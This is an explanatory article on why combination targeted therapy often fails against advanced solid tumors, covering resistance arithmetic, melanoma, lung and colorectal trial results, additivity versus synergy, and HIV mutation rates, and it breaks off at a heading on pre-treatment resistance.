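# Why combination targeted therapy often fails against cancer

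## What targeted drugs are and why doctors combine them

Combination targeted therapy treats cancer with two or more drugs at the same time, each of which blocks a particular molecule that the cancer depends on. Doctors use it against several advanced solid tumors, which are cancers that form a mass in an organ such as the skin or lung and have spread to other parts of the body. Some cancer cells are resistant to a drug, meaning they can keep multiplying at a dose that patients can tolerate. Doctors combine drugs because a cell that resists one should still die from another.

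The same reasoning has worked well against HIV, where drug combinations turned a fatal disease into a manageable chronic condition, according to the 2026 review *Two Worlds, One Battle*. Results in advanced solid tumors are much poorer. Chatterjee and Bivona (2019) observe in *Polytherapy and Targeted Cancer Drug Resistance* that even the most effective treatments often fail to produce a complete and lasting response. Typically the tumor shrinks, sometimes a great deal, and then grows back.

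### How a tumor grows and what a targeted drug blocks

A tumor is a population of cells that multiply without the normal limits. A cell's DNA contains genes, which are instructions for making proteins. When a cell divides, it copies its DNA and occasionally makes errors, called mutations. Most mutations have no effect, but a few alter proteins that control cell division. A cell that collects enough of these mutations multiplies when it should not and passes them on to its descendants. Biologists call a group of cells that descend from one cell and share its mutations a clone. Cells keep mutating as the tumor grows, so a large tumor contains many smaller clones with different mutations. Leukemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells, develops in the same way but doesn't form a solid mass.

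Melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells, shows how a targeted drug works. About 40 to 60 percent of skin melanomas carry a mutation in a gene called BRAF, according to the 2025 review *Pathway-Specific Therapeutic Modulation of Melanoma*. The BRAF protein is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on by attaching a phosphate group to them. In a healthy cell, a growth signal from outside activates a protein called RAS, RAS activates BRAF, BRAF activates MEK, MEK activates ERK, and ERK sets off cell division. The most common BRAF mutation changes one DNA letter, turning GTG into GAG, which replaces one amino acid in the protein, according to the 2010 commentary *Incidence of the V600K mutation among melanoma patients with BRAF mutations*. This leaves BRAF permanently on, whether or not a signal arrives from RAS.

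Vemurafenib, a BRAF inhibitor, occupies the pocket where BRAF normally binds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. MEK and ERK then stop signaling, the cancer cells stop dividing, and many of them die. Chemotherapy, by contrast, attacks dividing cells in general, including healthy ones in the bone marrow and gut.

In 2011 a large trial compared vemurafenib with the chemotherapy drug dacarbazine in patients whose melanomas had the mutation. Tumors shrank substantially in nearly half of the patients on vemurafenib and in fewer than a tenth of those on dacarbazine, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Median progression-free survival, the time from the start of treatment until the cancer grows or the patient dies, was 5.3 months with vemurafenib and 1.6 months with dacarbazine. The 2014 review *Overcoming resistance to BRAF inhibition in BRAF-mutated metastatic melanoma* reports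 that, with longer follow-up, median overall survival was 13.6 months with vemurafenib and 9.7 months with dacarbazine. It also reports that about 15 percent of patients on BRAF inhibitors had no tumor shrinkage. Most patients developed resistance during treatment.

### How resistant cells take over

Resistance spreads through a tumor by natural selection. In a 2011 UCSF article, the evolutionary biologist Carlo Maley gives the three conditions for natural selection: members of a population vary, the variation is heritable, and it affects their survival and reproduction. Tumors under treatment meet all three. Maley adds that every known cancer therapy selects for resistance.

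A tumor can become resistant to a drug even if the drug causes no mutations. Suppose a tumor has a billion cells, and one in a million happens to resist the drug before treatment starts. The drug kills all but those thousand cells, and the tumor may seem to have disappeared from scans. After twenty doublings, there are about a billion cells again, and nearly all of them resist the drug.

A small change can make a cancer resistant to a targeted drug. Jeffrey Engelman, an oncologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, described two usual routes to resistance in the Institute of Medicine's *Facilitating Collaborations to Develop Combination Investigational Cancer Therapies* (2012). Either a mutation alters the drug's target so that it keeps working despite the drug, or the cell activates the same growth machinery through another pathway that bypasses the target. In melanoma, a mutation can also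 occur further down the same pathway. About 7 percent of melanomas that have become resistant to BRAF inhibitors carry mutations in MEK, according to the 2025 review *Molecular Basis of BRAF Inhibitor Resistance in Melanoma*. If MEK is active on its own, blocking BRAF above it achieves little.

Lloyd Law of the US National Cancer Institute observed drug resistance in cancer long before targeted drugs existed. In *Resistance in Leukemic Cells to an Adenine Antagonist, 6-Mercaptopurine* (1953), he injected mice with leukemia cells and treated them daily with the chemotherapy drug 6-mercaptopurine, then repeatedly took the cells that had grown despite treatment and put them into new mice. The drug nearly doubled the survival of mice with the original leukemia, from 7.9 days to 14.8. It made almost no difference against the leukemia produced by the repeated transfers, with treated mice living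 10.0 days and untreated mice 9.9. Law's earlier work had led him to think that such drugs merely select mutants, and that the resistance is stable and heritable.

Law then tried other drugs on the resistant leukemia. Chemical relatives of 6-mercaptopurine that had worked on the original cells no longer worked. Methotrexate, which interferes with the cell's use of folic acid, worked better than before and extended survival from 9.9 days to 28.8. So cells resistant to one drug were still vulnerable to a different kind of drug.

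### The multiplication rule

The case for giving both kinds of drug at once rests on a short calculation. If one cell in a million resists drug A, and one in a million resists drug B, and the two resistances are independent, then one cell in a million million resists both. In symbols, the doubly resistant fraction is

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

and a population of N cells will contain, on average, N × p(A) × p(B) doubly resistant cells. For the billion-cell tumor this comes to 0.001. Only about one such tumor in a thousand would contain a cell able to survive the pair.

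Giving the same two drugs one after the other loses this advantage. Drug A alone leaves a thousand survivors, which grow back into a billion cells that all resist A. One in a million of those, or about a thousand, will also resist B, so the tumor already contains cells that resist both drugs when the doctor switches to B.

Law made the calculation in the early 1950s with slightly different figures, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, which multiply to 10⁻¹¹. In *Drug independence and the curability of cancer by combination chemotherapy*, Pomeroy, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) recount his example, note that tuberculosis inspired it, and propose naming the principle "Law independence" after him.

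### From tuberculosis to leukemia

Streptomycin, discovered in 1944, was the first antibiotic to work well against tuberculosis, but the bacteria soon became resistant to it. In one patient's sputum, the share of resistant bacteria could rise from 1 in 88,750 at the start of treatment to 1 in 367 five weeks later (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017, *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*). Britain's Medical Research Council therefore tested streptomycin together with a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS). After 120 days, 70 percent of cases treated with streptomycin alone had become resistant to it, compared with at most 9 percent of those treated with both drugs.

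Adding a third drug, isoniazid, produced what doctors regarded as the first curative regimen, with relapse rates as low as 4 percent in some groups of patients. Kerantzas and Jacobs attribute much of its success to the multiplication rule. If about 1 bacterium in 10⁵ resists each drug, 1 in 10¹⁵ resists all three, while a patient with severe disease harbors perhaps 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ bacteria. This may also be why two drugs were not quite enough for the worst cases. About 1 bacterium in 10¹⁰ would resist both, so the most heavily infected patients would each harbor about one.

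In 1948 Sidney Farber and colleagues reported temporary remissions in five children with leukemia after treatment with a single drug, aminopterin, according to the 2024 history *Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*. In the 1960s the American oncologists Emil Frei and Emil Freireich calculated what a cure would require. Experiments in mice had shown that a given dose kills the same fraction of leukemia cells, however many there are. Frei and Freireich assumed that the fractions surviving each drug multiply, so if one cell in a thousand survives drug A and one in a thousand survives drug B, one in a million survives both. They estimated that a patient had about 10¹² leukemia cells, so a cure would require treatment that left fewer than one cell in 10¹² alive.

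By that estimate, two or three drugs would not be enough, but four might cure some children. The four-drug regimen that followed, VAMP, cured a fraction of patients. It included 6-mercaptopurine and methotrexate, the two drugs from Law's mouse experiment.

Frei and Freireich's multiplication resembles Law's, but Pomeroy and colleagues insist that the two count different things. Law counted cells with inherited resistance, while Frei and Freireich counted every cell left alive, including sensitive cells that survived by chance. Both calculations matter for a cure, because a weak combination can leave millions of sensitive cells behind even if no cell in the body resists both drugs.

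Oncologists applied the same reasoning to targeted drugs once it was clear that single drugs worked only briefly. At the Institute of Medicine workshop, Engelman put the average time to progression at about a year, even for the most publicized responses, and concluded that combinations would be necessary. He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on Law's arithmetic. Blocking one kinase often causes a rebound in a backup pathway, which weakens the drug's effect from the start. A second drug can block that pathway.

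### What the rule takes for granted

The multiplication rule is established probability theory, but whether it describes a particular patient's cancer depends on four assumptions.

Resistance to one drug must be independent of resistance to the other. Law's mice already showed how this can fail, since a single resistant line withstood a whole family of related drugs. Resistance to several drugs from a single change is cross-resistance, and a little of it does a lot of damage. Pomeroy and colleagues give a formula for the doubly resistant fraction when the two resistances have a correlation ρ:

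p(A and B) = p(A) − p(A) × (1 − p(B)) × (1 − ρ)

where A is the drug to which resistance is rarer. With both frequencies at one in a million and a correlation of only 0.1, the answer is about one in ten million. That is 100,000 times the figure for independent resistances, and the billion-cell tumor would now contain about a hundred doubly resistant cells. For decades researchers had no practical way to measure cross-resistance on a large scale. Palmer, Chidley and Sorger (2019), in *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, did so by tagging a million mutated lymphoma cells with DNA barcodes and exposing them to each drug of a curative regimen separately. Resistance to several drugs was close to the minimum that the rule predicts, but this was a chemotherapy-based combination with a record of cures, so it is no guide to targeted drugs in general.

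Each drug in a combination must also work at the dose the patient actually receives. In the tuberculosis trials, patients who took streptomycin with five grams of PAS a day improved adequately, but 41 percent of them developed streptomycin resistance within five months, compared with 7 percent of those who took 20 grams. Laboratory results can mislead because researchers often use concentrations that no patient could sustain. *Improving anticancer drug development begins with cell culture* (Eastman, 2016) gives the example of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that peaks at about 10 micromolar in a patient's blood and has a half-life of under an hour. Some experiments expose cells to 100 micromolar for one to three days.

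The rule also depends on resistance being a rare, stable trait that a cell either inherits or lacks. Resistance in Law's leukemia fit this description, persisting through 39 transfers from mouse to mouse. But if ordinary cells can become resistant after exposure to the drug, without any mutation, there is no small, fixed fraction of resistant cells to multiply.

Finally, the cancer must have few enough cells that one resistant to both drugs is unlikely to exist. The Institute of Cancer Research describes resistance as a "numbers game" that depends on how many cells there are and how often they mutate. If one cell in 10¹² resists both drugs, a tumor of a billion cells is unlikely to contain one. A patient with 10¹² cancer cells, the number that Frei and Freireich assumed for leukemia, would have one on average.

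The early designers of drug combinations followed guidelines for choosing drugs. Each drug had to be active alone and act in a different way from the others, and patients had to be able to take them together at nearly full doses. Pomeroy and colleagues point out that it is still unclear why combinations that follow these guidelines fail to cure many cancers.

### What counts as success

A treatment can succeed in three ways. It can lengthen survival; vemurafenib raised the median by about four months. It can bring durable control, meaning the disease persists but stays suppressed for many years. Or it can eradicate the disease, which in cancer means killing every tumor cell while sparing enough normal cells for the patient to live.

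HIV treatment controls the virus but doesn't clear it from the body, so patients keep taking the drugs. In tuberculosis and childhood leukemia, successful treatment eradicates the disease from the body. In *HIV cure and cancer immunotherapy* (2018), the HIV researcher Steven Deeks reserves the word "remission" for suppression that lasts without any therapy, and reports that most experts think this is easier to achieve than a complete cure.

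The multiplication rule matters more for some of these aims than for others. Eradication and durable control both require that no cell survives that can grow in the presence of all the drugs and take over. Longer survival requires much less. Suppose drug A works in 30 percent of patients and drug B in 20 percent, and that response to one is unrelated to response to the other. If everyone gets both, 44 percent will respond (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), even if each patient benefits only from whichever drug works best for them. This is called independent action. Frei's group observed it in an early leukemia trial, where the remission rate on two drugs matched the rate they had calculated from each drug alone. A combination can therefore do better in a trial than any of its drugs alone without preventing resistance in any patient.

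## What trials of targeted combinations have found

In large randomized trials in advanced melanoma, lung cancer and colorectal cancer, patients on targeted combinations generally lived longer than those in the comparison groups, by more than a year in two of the main trials. But in each of the main trials with results, at least half of the patients on the combination had died or seen their cancer grow within two years.

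Most trials report median progression-free survival, but this median can rise by many months while nearly all patients still relapse. The share of patients still free of progression after several years better shows durable control. Overall survival matters most to patients, but it also depends on the treatments they receive after the trial drugs stop working.

### Melanoma

The combination of BRAF and MEK inhibitors has the longest trial record. The MEK inhibitor can still interrupt the growth signal if a cell gets past the block on BRAF.

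Three phase III trials, the large studies that usually determine whether a treatment enters practice, tested a BRAF inhibitor combined with a MEK inhibitor. COMBI-d compared the BRAF inhibitor dabrafenib plus the MEK inhibitor trametinib with dabrafenib plus a placebo in 423 patients. COMBI-v compared dabrafenib plus trametinib with vemurafenib in 704 patients. COLUMBUS compared the BRAF inhibitor encorafenib plus the MEK inhibitor binimetinib with encorafenib alone and vemurafenib alone in 577 patients. The reviews *Treatment of Advanced Metastatic Melanoma* and *Significance of BRAF Kinase Inhibitors for Melanoma Treatment* report the COMBI results, and *Abstract 1113P*, by Schadendorf, Dummer and colleagues, reports the COLUMBUS results.

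| Trial | Treatment | Patients whose tumors shrank substantially | Median progression-free survival (months) | Median overall survival (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMBI-d | dabrafenib + trametinib | 69% | 11.0 | 25.1 |
| | dabrafenib | 53% | 8.8 | 18.7 |
| COMBI-v | dabrafenib + trametinib | 64% | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| | vemurafenib | 51% | 7.3 | 17.8 |
| COLUMBUS | encorafenib + binimetinib | 64% | 14.9 | 33.6 |
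| | encorafenib | 52% | 9.6 | 23.5 |
| | vemurafenib | 41% | 7.3 | 16.9 |

A fourth trial, coBRIM, found similar results for vemurafenib plus the MEK inhibitor cobimetinib. Median progression-free survival was 12.3 months with the combination and 7.2 months with vemurafenib alone, according to *Molecular Targeting of the BRAF Proto-Oncogene/Mitogen-Activated Protein Kinase (MAPK) Pathway across Cancers*.

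The second drug helped in all four trials. Its effect in COLUMBUS is harder to measure because patients on the combination took 450 mg of encorafenib a day, while those on encorafenib alone took 300 mg.

After three years in the COMBI-d trial, only 22 percent of patients on dabrafenib plus trametinib were free of progression, compared with 12 percent on dabrafenib alone, and 44 percent were alive, compared with 32 percent. eviQ's *1619 Melanoma metastatic daBRAFEnib and tRAMEtinib*, an Australian treatment protocol, reports these figures and adds that 90 percent of the combination patients who were progression-free at three years were still taking both drugs. For most of them, the cancer was controlled during continuing treatment, and it is unknown how many could have stopped.

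*Five-year outcomes with dabrafenib plus trametinib in metastatic melanoma* (Robert, Grob and colleagues, 2019) pooled data from the 563 patients who received both drugs in the two COMBI trials. Of these patients, 21 percent were free of progression at four years and 19 percent at five. The small drop suggests that a minority of patients get lasting control. At five years, 34 percent were alive.

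Patients with less advanced disease did better. Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) is an enzyme that tends to be high in the blood when a cancer is extensive or growing fast. eviQ reports five-year progression-free survival of 25 percent among patients with normal LDH and 8 percent among those with high LDH. Of the patients who had normal LDH and tumors in fewer than three organs, 55 percent were alive at five years. These results fit the idea that fewer cancer cells means fewer resistant ones, but LDH also reflects how aggressive a cancer is, so the comparison can't establish that this is why those patients did better.

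Complete responses, in which all visible tumor disappears, occurred in 109 of the 563 patients, but even these often didn't last. According to *BRAF Gene and Melanoma*, only 49 percent of those 109 patients were alive and free of progression at five years, and the median complete response lasted about three years. Scans can miss a very large number of cancer cells, so many may remain after all visible tumor disappears.

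COLUMBUS has the longest follow-up of any phase III trial combining a BRAF inhibitor with a MEK inhibitor. Schadendorf and colleagues estimate that 21.2 percent of patients on the combination were free of progression at seven years, compared with 15.8 percent on encorafenib alone and 6.4 percent on vemurafenib. The combination's advantage over vemurafenib is large, but its advantage over encorafenib alone is about five percentage points, with wide and overlapping margins of error (14.7 to 28.4 percent for the combination and 9.3 to 23.8 percent for encorafenib alone).

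At seven years, more patients were alive in the encorafenib-alone group (31.7 percent) than in the combination group (27.4 percent) or the vemurafenib group (18.2 percent). The gap between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. Later treatment may also have contributed, since 28 percent of patients in the encorafenib-alone group later received more BRAF or MEK inhibitors, compared with 15 percent in the combination group. More than 40 percent of patients in every group later received checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that release a brake on the immune system.

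The *COLUMBUS 7-year update* (2024) reports that 34 patients across all three groups, about 6 percent of those enrolled, had tumors that had shrunk and were still under control at seven years. The progression-free percentages are higher partly because they are statistical estimates that account for patients who left the study early.

### Lung cancer

Some lung cancers depend on a mutated form of EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface that receives growth signals. Osimertinib blocks the part of EGFR inside the cell. Tumors often become resistant to it by activating a different receptor, MET, or by changing the inner part of EGFR.

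Amivantamab is an antibody that attaches to both EGFR and MET from outside the cell, so changes to the inner part of EGFR don't prevent it from binding. Lazertinib works much like osimertinib. The review *Amivantamab Plus Lazertinib and Platin-Based Chemotherapy Plus Osimertinib in EGFR-Mutant NSCLC* explains that researchers hoped the combination would counteract resistance before it developed. This is similar to Law's reasoning, in which the second drug is chosen to kill the cells that would survive the first.

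The MARIPOSA trial tested the idea in 1,074 previously untreated patients. Two-fifths received amivantamab plus lazertinib, two-fifths received osimertinib, and one-fifth received lazertinib alone. Median progression-free survival was 23.7 months with the combination and 16.6 months with osimertinib, according to *Optimizing first-line therapy for advanced EGFR-mutated NSCLC*. After three years, 60 percent of patients on the combination were alive, compared with 51 percent on osimertinib. By 42 months the gap had widened slightly, to 56 percent against 44 percent, according to data presented in 2025 and reported in *Efficacy and safety of approved cellular therapies and bispecific antibodies*.

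*Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer with Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor (EGFR) Common Mutations* reports that tumors shrank substantially in 86 percent of patients on the combination and 85 percent on osimertinib. The combination made responses last longer rather than reaching a new group of patients whose cancers would not have responded to osimertinib. This fits the hope that amivantamab would delay resistance. Patients with cancer in the liver, whose outlook is worse, also benefited, with a median of 18.2 months on the combination against 11.0 on osimertinib.

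Even so, half of the patients on the combination died or saw their cancer progress within two years. MARIPOSA is too recent to have seven-year results like those from COLUMBUS.

### Colorectal cancer

About 8 to 12 percent of colorectal cancers carry the BRAF mutation that is common in melanoma, but vemurafenib alone does little against them. *Targeting the KRAS Oncogene for Patients with Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* attributes this to the kind of feedback Engelman described, in which blocking BRAF makes EGFR more active and restarts the growth signal.

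The BEACON trial therefore blocked both BRAF and EGFR in previously treated patients. One group received encorafenib and cetuximab, an antibody against EGFR. Another received those two drugs plus binimetinib, and a control group received chemotherapy with cetuximab. The 2026 review *EGFR Signaling in Colorectal Cancer* gives median survival as 8.4 months with two targeted drugs, 9.0 with three and 5.4 in the control group. Another review, *A New Era of Salvage-Line Treatment for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, puts the control group's median survival at 5.9 months and reports that tumors shrank substantially in 20 percent of patients on two drugs, 26 percent on three and 2 percent of controls.

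Adding the third drug therefore brought little benefit and increased side effects, so the pair became standard. In 2026, Arsalan, Sawaira and colleagues, in *Comparative efficacy and safety of second- and later-line BRAF-targeted regimens*, pooled the trials of such regimens and concluded that three-drug regimens may delay progression further, but that any extra gain in overall survival is uncertain.

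BREAKWATER tested the same pair, encorafenib and cetuximab, as initial treatment. It compared the pair plus a chemotherapy regimen called mFOLFOX6 with standard chemotherapy. A third group received only the two targeted drugs, but investigators closed it after 158 patients, according to the *Report from the 27th Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference*.

This trial's results were the most impressive in the group. The *Eastern Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference 2025* reports median survival of 30.3 months with the targeted drugs and chemotherapy, twice the 15.1 months with standard treatment. Median progression-free survival rose from 7.1 months to 12.8, so the typical cancer was still growing again after about a year. *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer*, the trial's first published analysis, found that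 responses lasted only somewhat longer with the targeted drugs, a median of 13.9 months compared with 11.1 without them.

Researchers are trying a similar approach against KRAS, one of the RAS proteins that activate BRAF. Drugs that block KRAS G12C, a mutated form of the protein, have had limited success on their own in colorectal cancer. In April 2026, the phase III trial CodeBreaK 301 was still testing a combination of the KRAS inhibitor sotorasib, the EGFR antibody panitumumab and chemotherapy. Its control group received chemotherapy with or without bevacizumab, a drug that restricts a tumor's blood supply. Researchers don't yet know whether early treatment with a KRAS combination can control colorectal cancer for years.

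### Independent action

Some of the gain in these trials may come from independent action, in which each patient benefits only from the drug that works best for them.

Suppose drug A holds back the cancer for 12 months in 30 of every 100 patients. It does nothing for the other 70, whose cancers have grown by the first scan at two months. Drug B also holds back the cancer for 12 months, but only in a different 30 patients.

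| Treatment | Cancer grows at 2 months | Cancer grows at 12 months | Average time to growth | Median time to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 70 patients | 30 patients | 5 months | 2 months |
| Drug B | 70 patients | 30 patients | 5 months | 2 months |
| Both | 40 patients | 60 patients | 8 months | 12 months |

With both drugs, twice as many patients benefit, and the median time before the cancer grows rises from 2 months to 12. But each patient does only as well as they would have done on the better drug alone, and after a year every cancer has grown, as with a single drug. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the drugs worked together against resistance.

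The gain from combining two drugs depends on how much the patients who benefit from one overlap with those who benefit from the other. If each drug benefits 30 percent of patients, and benefit from one is unrelated to benefit from the other, 51 percent benefit from at least one (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If the same 30 percent benefit from both, the combination is no better than either drug alone.

Palmer and Sorger tested whether this could explain trial results in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability* (2017). They simulated patients by drawing one progression-free survival time from the trial results for drug A and another from those for drug B, then assigning each patient the longer of the two. They compared this simulated group with the patients who had taken both drugs.

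For this they needed to know how closely a patient's response to one drug tracks their response to another. Trials can't measure that directly, so they used experiments in which other researchers had implanted pieces of human tumors in mice and tested many drugs on each tumor. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the same tumors respond best to both drugs, the average correlation was 0.37. For a targeted drug and a chemotherapy drug it was 0.28.

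The mouse data include a real case similar to the example above. Among 41 stomach tumors, 27 percent went at least three months without progression on alpelisib, and 17 percent did so on an experimental drug, LLM871. The two drugs mostly worked on different tumors, so giving each tumor the better of the two would have raised the share to 41 percent.

In patients, the clearest match between prediction and result came from two checkpoint inhibitors for melanoma, ipilimumab and nivolumab. Tumors shrank substantially in 24 percent of patients on ipilimumab and 54 percent on nivolumab. If responses to the two drugs were unrelated, 65 percent of patients would be expected to respond to at least one, which is the same percentage that responded to the combination. Median progression-free survival was 3 months on ipilimumab, 7 months on nivolumab and about 13 months on both. A simulation that assumed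 a modest correlation of 0.25 between responses to the two drugs also gave about 13 months.

Palmer and Sorger found that independent action, in which each patient benefits only from whichever drug works better for them, was enough to explain the benefit of about two-thirds of the combinations they examined. One was dabrafenib plus trametinib, which oncologists had chosen on molecular grounds. Median progression-free survival was 9.3 months in both the trial and a simulation of independent action.

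That match is uncertain. The simulation assumed a correlation of around 0.28 between responses to BRAF and MEK inhibitors, but the correlation in the mouse experiments was 0.72. Using the higher figure would shrink the predicted gain and leave more of the actual gain unexplained. Palmer and Sorger also used the 2014 report of COMBI-d, and with longer follow-up, median progression-free survival on the pair rose to 11.0 months. BRAF and MEK inhibitors may therefore well do more together than independent action predicts.

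Under the multiplication rule, two drugs given together should do far better than the same drugs given in succession. Under independent action, where each patient benefits from only one drug, the timing matters much less. Palmer and Sorger found such a case in colorectal cancer, where cetuximab lengthened survival by about as much when given alone after chemotherapy had failed as when given with chemotherapy from the start. They caution that about 20 percent of those patients were still alive when the trials ended, so the comparison leaves out the people who lived longest.

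### Additivity and synergy

In the remaining third of combinations, patients did better than independent action predicts. One of these combined two chemotherapy drugs, fluorouracil and oxaliplatin, for advanced pancreatic cancer. Median progression-free survival was 1.5 months on fluorouracil alone, 1.9 months on oxaliplatin alone, and 4.2 months on both. The simulation predicted only 2.0 months for the combination, so at least some patients must have benefited from both drugs.

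There are two ways this can happen. The drugs may be additive, meaning that each contributes the benefit it would have given alone. Or they may be synergistic, meaning that the combined benefit is greater than the sum. Hwangbo, Patterson and colleagues (2023), in *Additivity predicts the efficacy of most approved combination therapies for advanced cancer*, built a test to tell these apart. For an additive pair, a patient's progression-free survival (PFS) should be

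PFS(A and B) = PFS(A) + PFS(B) − PFS(untreated)

Suppose a patient's cancer would take 12 months to show growth on drug A, 5 on drug B and 2 without effective treatment. Independent action predicts 12 months on the combination, the longer of the two single-drug times. Additivity predicts 15, because it adds the two times and subtracts the 2 months that both include. Anything beyond 15 months would be synergy.

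Adding the months gained from each drug follows from simple assumptions about cell killing. Suppose drug A leaves one cell in eight alive, drug B leaves one in four, and the survivors double every month. After drug A, the tumor takes three doublings, or three months, to return to its original size. After drug B, it takes two. If the drugs kill independently, the surviving fractions multiply, as Frei and Freireich assumed for leukemia. One cell in 32 then survives both drugs, and regrowth takes five months, the sum of the two separate times.

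Two drugs can have fully additive effects in every patient and still not eradicate any of the cancers. Reducing a billion cancer cells to about one takes thirty halvings, and this pair produces only five.

Hwangbo and colleagues applied their test to combinations for advanced cancer that US regulators approved between 1995 and 2020. They found suitable data for 37, covering 13 types of cancer and 24,723 patients. Only two combinations did significantly better than additivity predicts. Another 25 were statistically indistinguishable from additive, nine fell short of additivity but matched independent action, and one fell short of both. Ten of the 25 additive combinations also fit independent action, because the two predictions are close when most patients benefit much more from one drug than the other. Independent action could therefore explain the results for 19 of the 37 combinations without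 any patient benefiting from more than one drug.

Hwangbo and colleagues also used the model to predict the results of 36 phase III trials published between 2014 and 2018, based on how each drug had performed separately. They correctly predicted all 27 successes and seven of the nine failures.

The evidence for synergy is weak in both cases. One was palbociclib plus letrozole for a type of breast cancer, but three closely related pairs were only additive, and the result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of combinations tested. The other was a three-drug treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. One of the drugs had been tested alone in patients who had already had at least three treatments, while most patients in the combination trial had had fewer. This probably made the drug look weaker alone than it was, which would make the combination look synergistic.

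Schlachter, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Additivity, Not Synergy, Underlies the Efficacy of Current Combination Regimens*, tested combinations with checkpoint inhibitors in urinary tract cancer. They also found additivity but no synergy, and one chemotherapy drug, carboplatin, was less than additive. Adam Palmer is an author of all three analyses, so they are not fully independent. A review from outside his group, *Lessons learned from 20 years of preclinical testing in pediatric cancers*, describes the evidence for additivity as convincing and well-documented synergy as rare among clinically successful combinations.

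These findings are limited because a combination counts as additive if its results don't differ significantly from the prediction, so a modest synergy could go undetected. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* makes the stronger objection that survival data from trials often can't distinguish additivity from synergy at all.

Hwangbo and colleagues also had to leave out 45 approved combinations because nobody had published results for one or more of the drugs alone at a matching dose. These combinations may be especially likely to include drugs that do little alone or that patients can't take together at full dose, and the analysis could have missed synergy among them. MARIPOSA and BREAKWATER reported too late to be included. MARIPOSA also had no group taking amivantamab alone, so its results can't show how much that drug would have contributed by itself.

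Independent action also cannot explain every success. Palmer and Sorger point out that in curable blood cancers, single drugs cure few or no patients, while combinations have cured up to 80 percent.

Among the solid tumors in these trials, colorectal cancer with a BRAF mutation provides the best evidence for synergy. BRAF inhibitors alone have little effect on this cancer, and in the BEACON trial cetuximab with chemotherapy shrank tumors in only 2 percent of patients, compared with 20 percent for encorafenib and cetuximab together. The feedback through EGFR explains why each drug would work poorly without the other. The evidence is indirect because BEACON did not test encorafenib alone.

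Synergy doesn't guarantee a large benefit, however. Hwangbo and colleagues point out that two drugs with effects of 1 each and a combined effect of 3 are synergistic, but still worse than two drugs with effects of 10 each that only add up to 20. In the BEACON trial, for example, patients on encorafenib and cetuximab lived for a median of 8.4 months.

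## Why three drugs hold back HIV

Three-drug treatment can suppress HIV for decades, even though the virus mutates quickly and infects enormous numbers of cells. Targeted combinations rarely suppress advanced solid tumors for that long.

HIV mainly infects CD4 T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune response. It carries its genes as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Inside a cell, a viral enzyme called reverse transcriptase copies the RNA into DNA, and another, integrase, inserts that DNA into the cell's own DNA. The cell then makes new virus particles, and a third enzyme, protease, cuts the viral proteins into their working form. Most HIV drugs block one of these three enzymes.

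### How often resistant virus arises

Reverse transcriptase makes about 3 × 10⁻⁵ errors per site per replication (Perelson and Ribeiro, 2013, *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*). About two-thirds of these errors swap one letter of the genetic code for another. Since each letter can change into any of three others, the chance of a particular swap at a given site is about 7 in a million per replication, or roughly 10⁻⁵.

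Measurements in patients support a rate of this size. *In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1* (Zanini, Puller and colleagues, 2017) tracked mutations in untreated patients at sites where a change barely affects the virus. The mutations accumulated at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per site per day, in line with results from cell cultures.

*Extremely High Mutation Rate of HIV-1 In Vivo* (Cuevas, Geller and colleagues, 2015) reported a mutation rate more than a hundred times higher in viral DNA inside patients' blood cells. But human antiviral enzymes caused 98 percent of those mutations, and many of the damaged genomes never produce virus that reaches the blood, so the lower rate is the better guide to resistance.

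*HIV-1 dynamics in vivo* (Perelson, Neumann and colleagues, 1996) estimated from a study of five patients that a patient produces about 10¹⁰ virus particles a day. Before treatment, the amount of virus in a patient's blood is roughly constant, so the body must clear particles as fast as infected cells make them. A protease inhibitor stops the production of infectious virus, and the speed of the decline that follows gives the clearance rate, and so the production rate before treatment.

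Far fewer cells become infected. Perelson and Ribeiro estimate about 10⁸ a day, while *Insight into treatment of HIV infection from viral dynamics models* (Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2018) gives a model-based figure nearer 10⁹.

If a particular resistance mutation has a chance of 10⁻⁵ per replication, and resistance to each drug requires one such mutation, the expected number of new mutants per day is

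N × (10⁻⁵)ᵏ

where N is the number of replications and k is the number of mutations required. The table uses 10¹⁰ particles and 10⁸ infected cells.

| Specific mutations required | New mutants per day, counting particles | New mutants per day, counting infected cells |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Two | 1 | 0.01 (one every 100 days) |
| Three | 0.00001 (one every 270 years) | 0.0000001 (one every 27,000 years) |

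Published papers use both methods. *Dynamics of HIV-1 Quasispecies during Antiviral Treatment Dissected Using Ultra-Deep Pyrosequencing* counts particles and concludes that every site in the genome mutates about 10⁵ times a day. *Triple Combination Antiviral Drug (TCAD)* (Hoopes, Driebe and colleagues, 2011) calculates a daily chance of 0.7 percent for a particular double mutant and 0.000007 percent for a triple mutant, close to the results from infected cells.

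Counting infected cells is a better way to estimate HIV's chances to mutate than counting virus particles. Most mutations arise when the virus copies its RNA into DNA, which happens once per newly infected cell. All the particles the cell then makes inherit the same errors, so counting particles counts one mutation many times. De Boer, Ribeiro and Perelson (2010) report in *Current Estimates for HIV-1 Production Imply Rapid Viral Clearance in Lymphoid Tissues* that a single infected cell makes between 1,000 and more than 10,000 particles. The body destroys nearly all of them before they infect another cell.

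### Resistant virus before treatment

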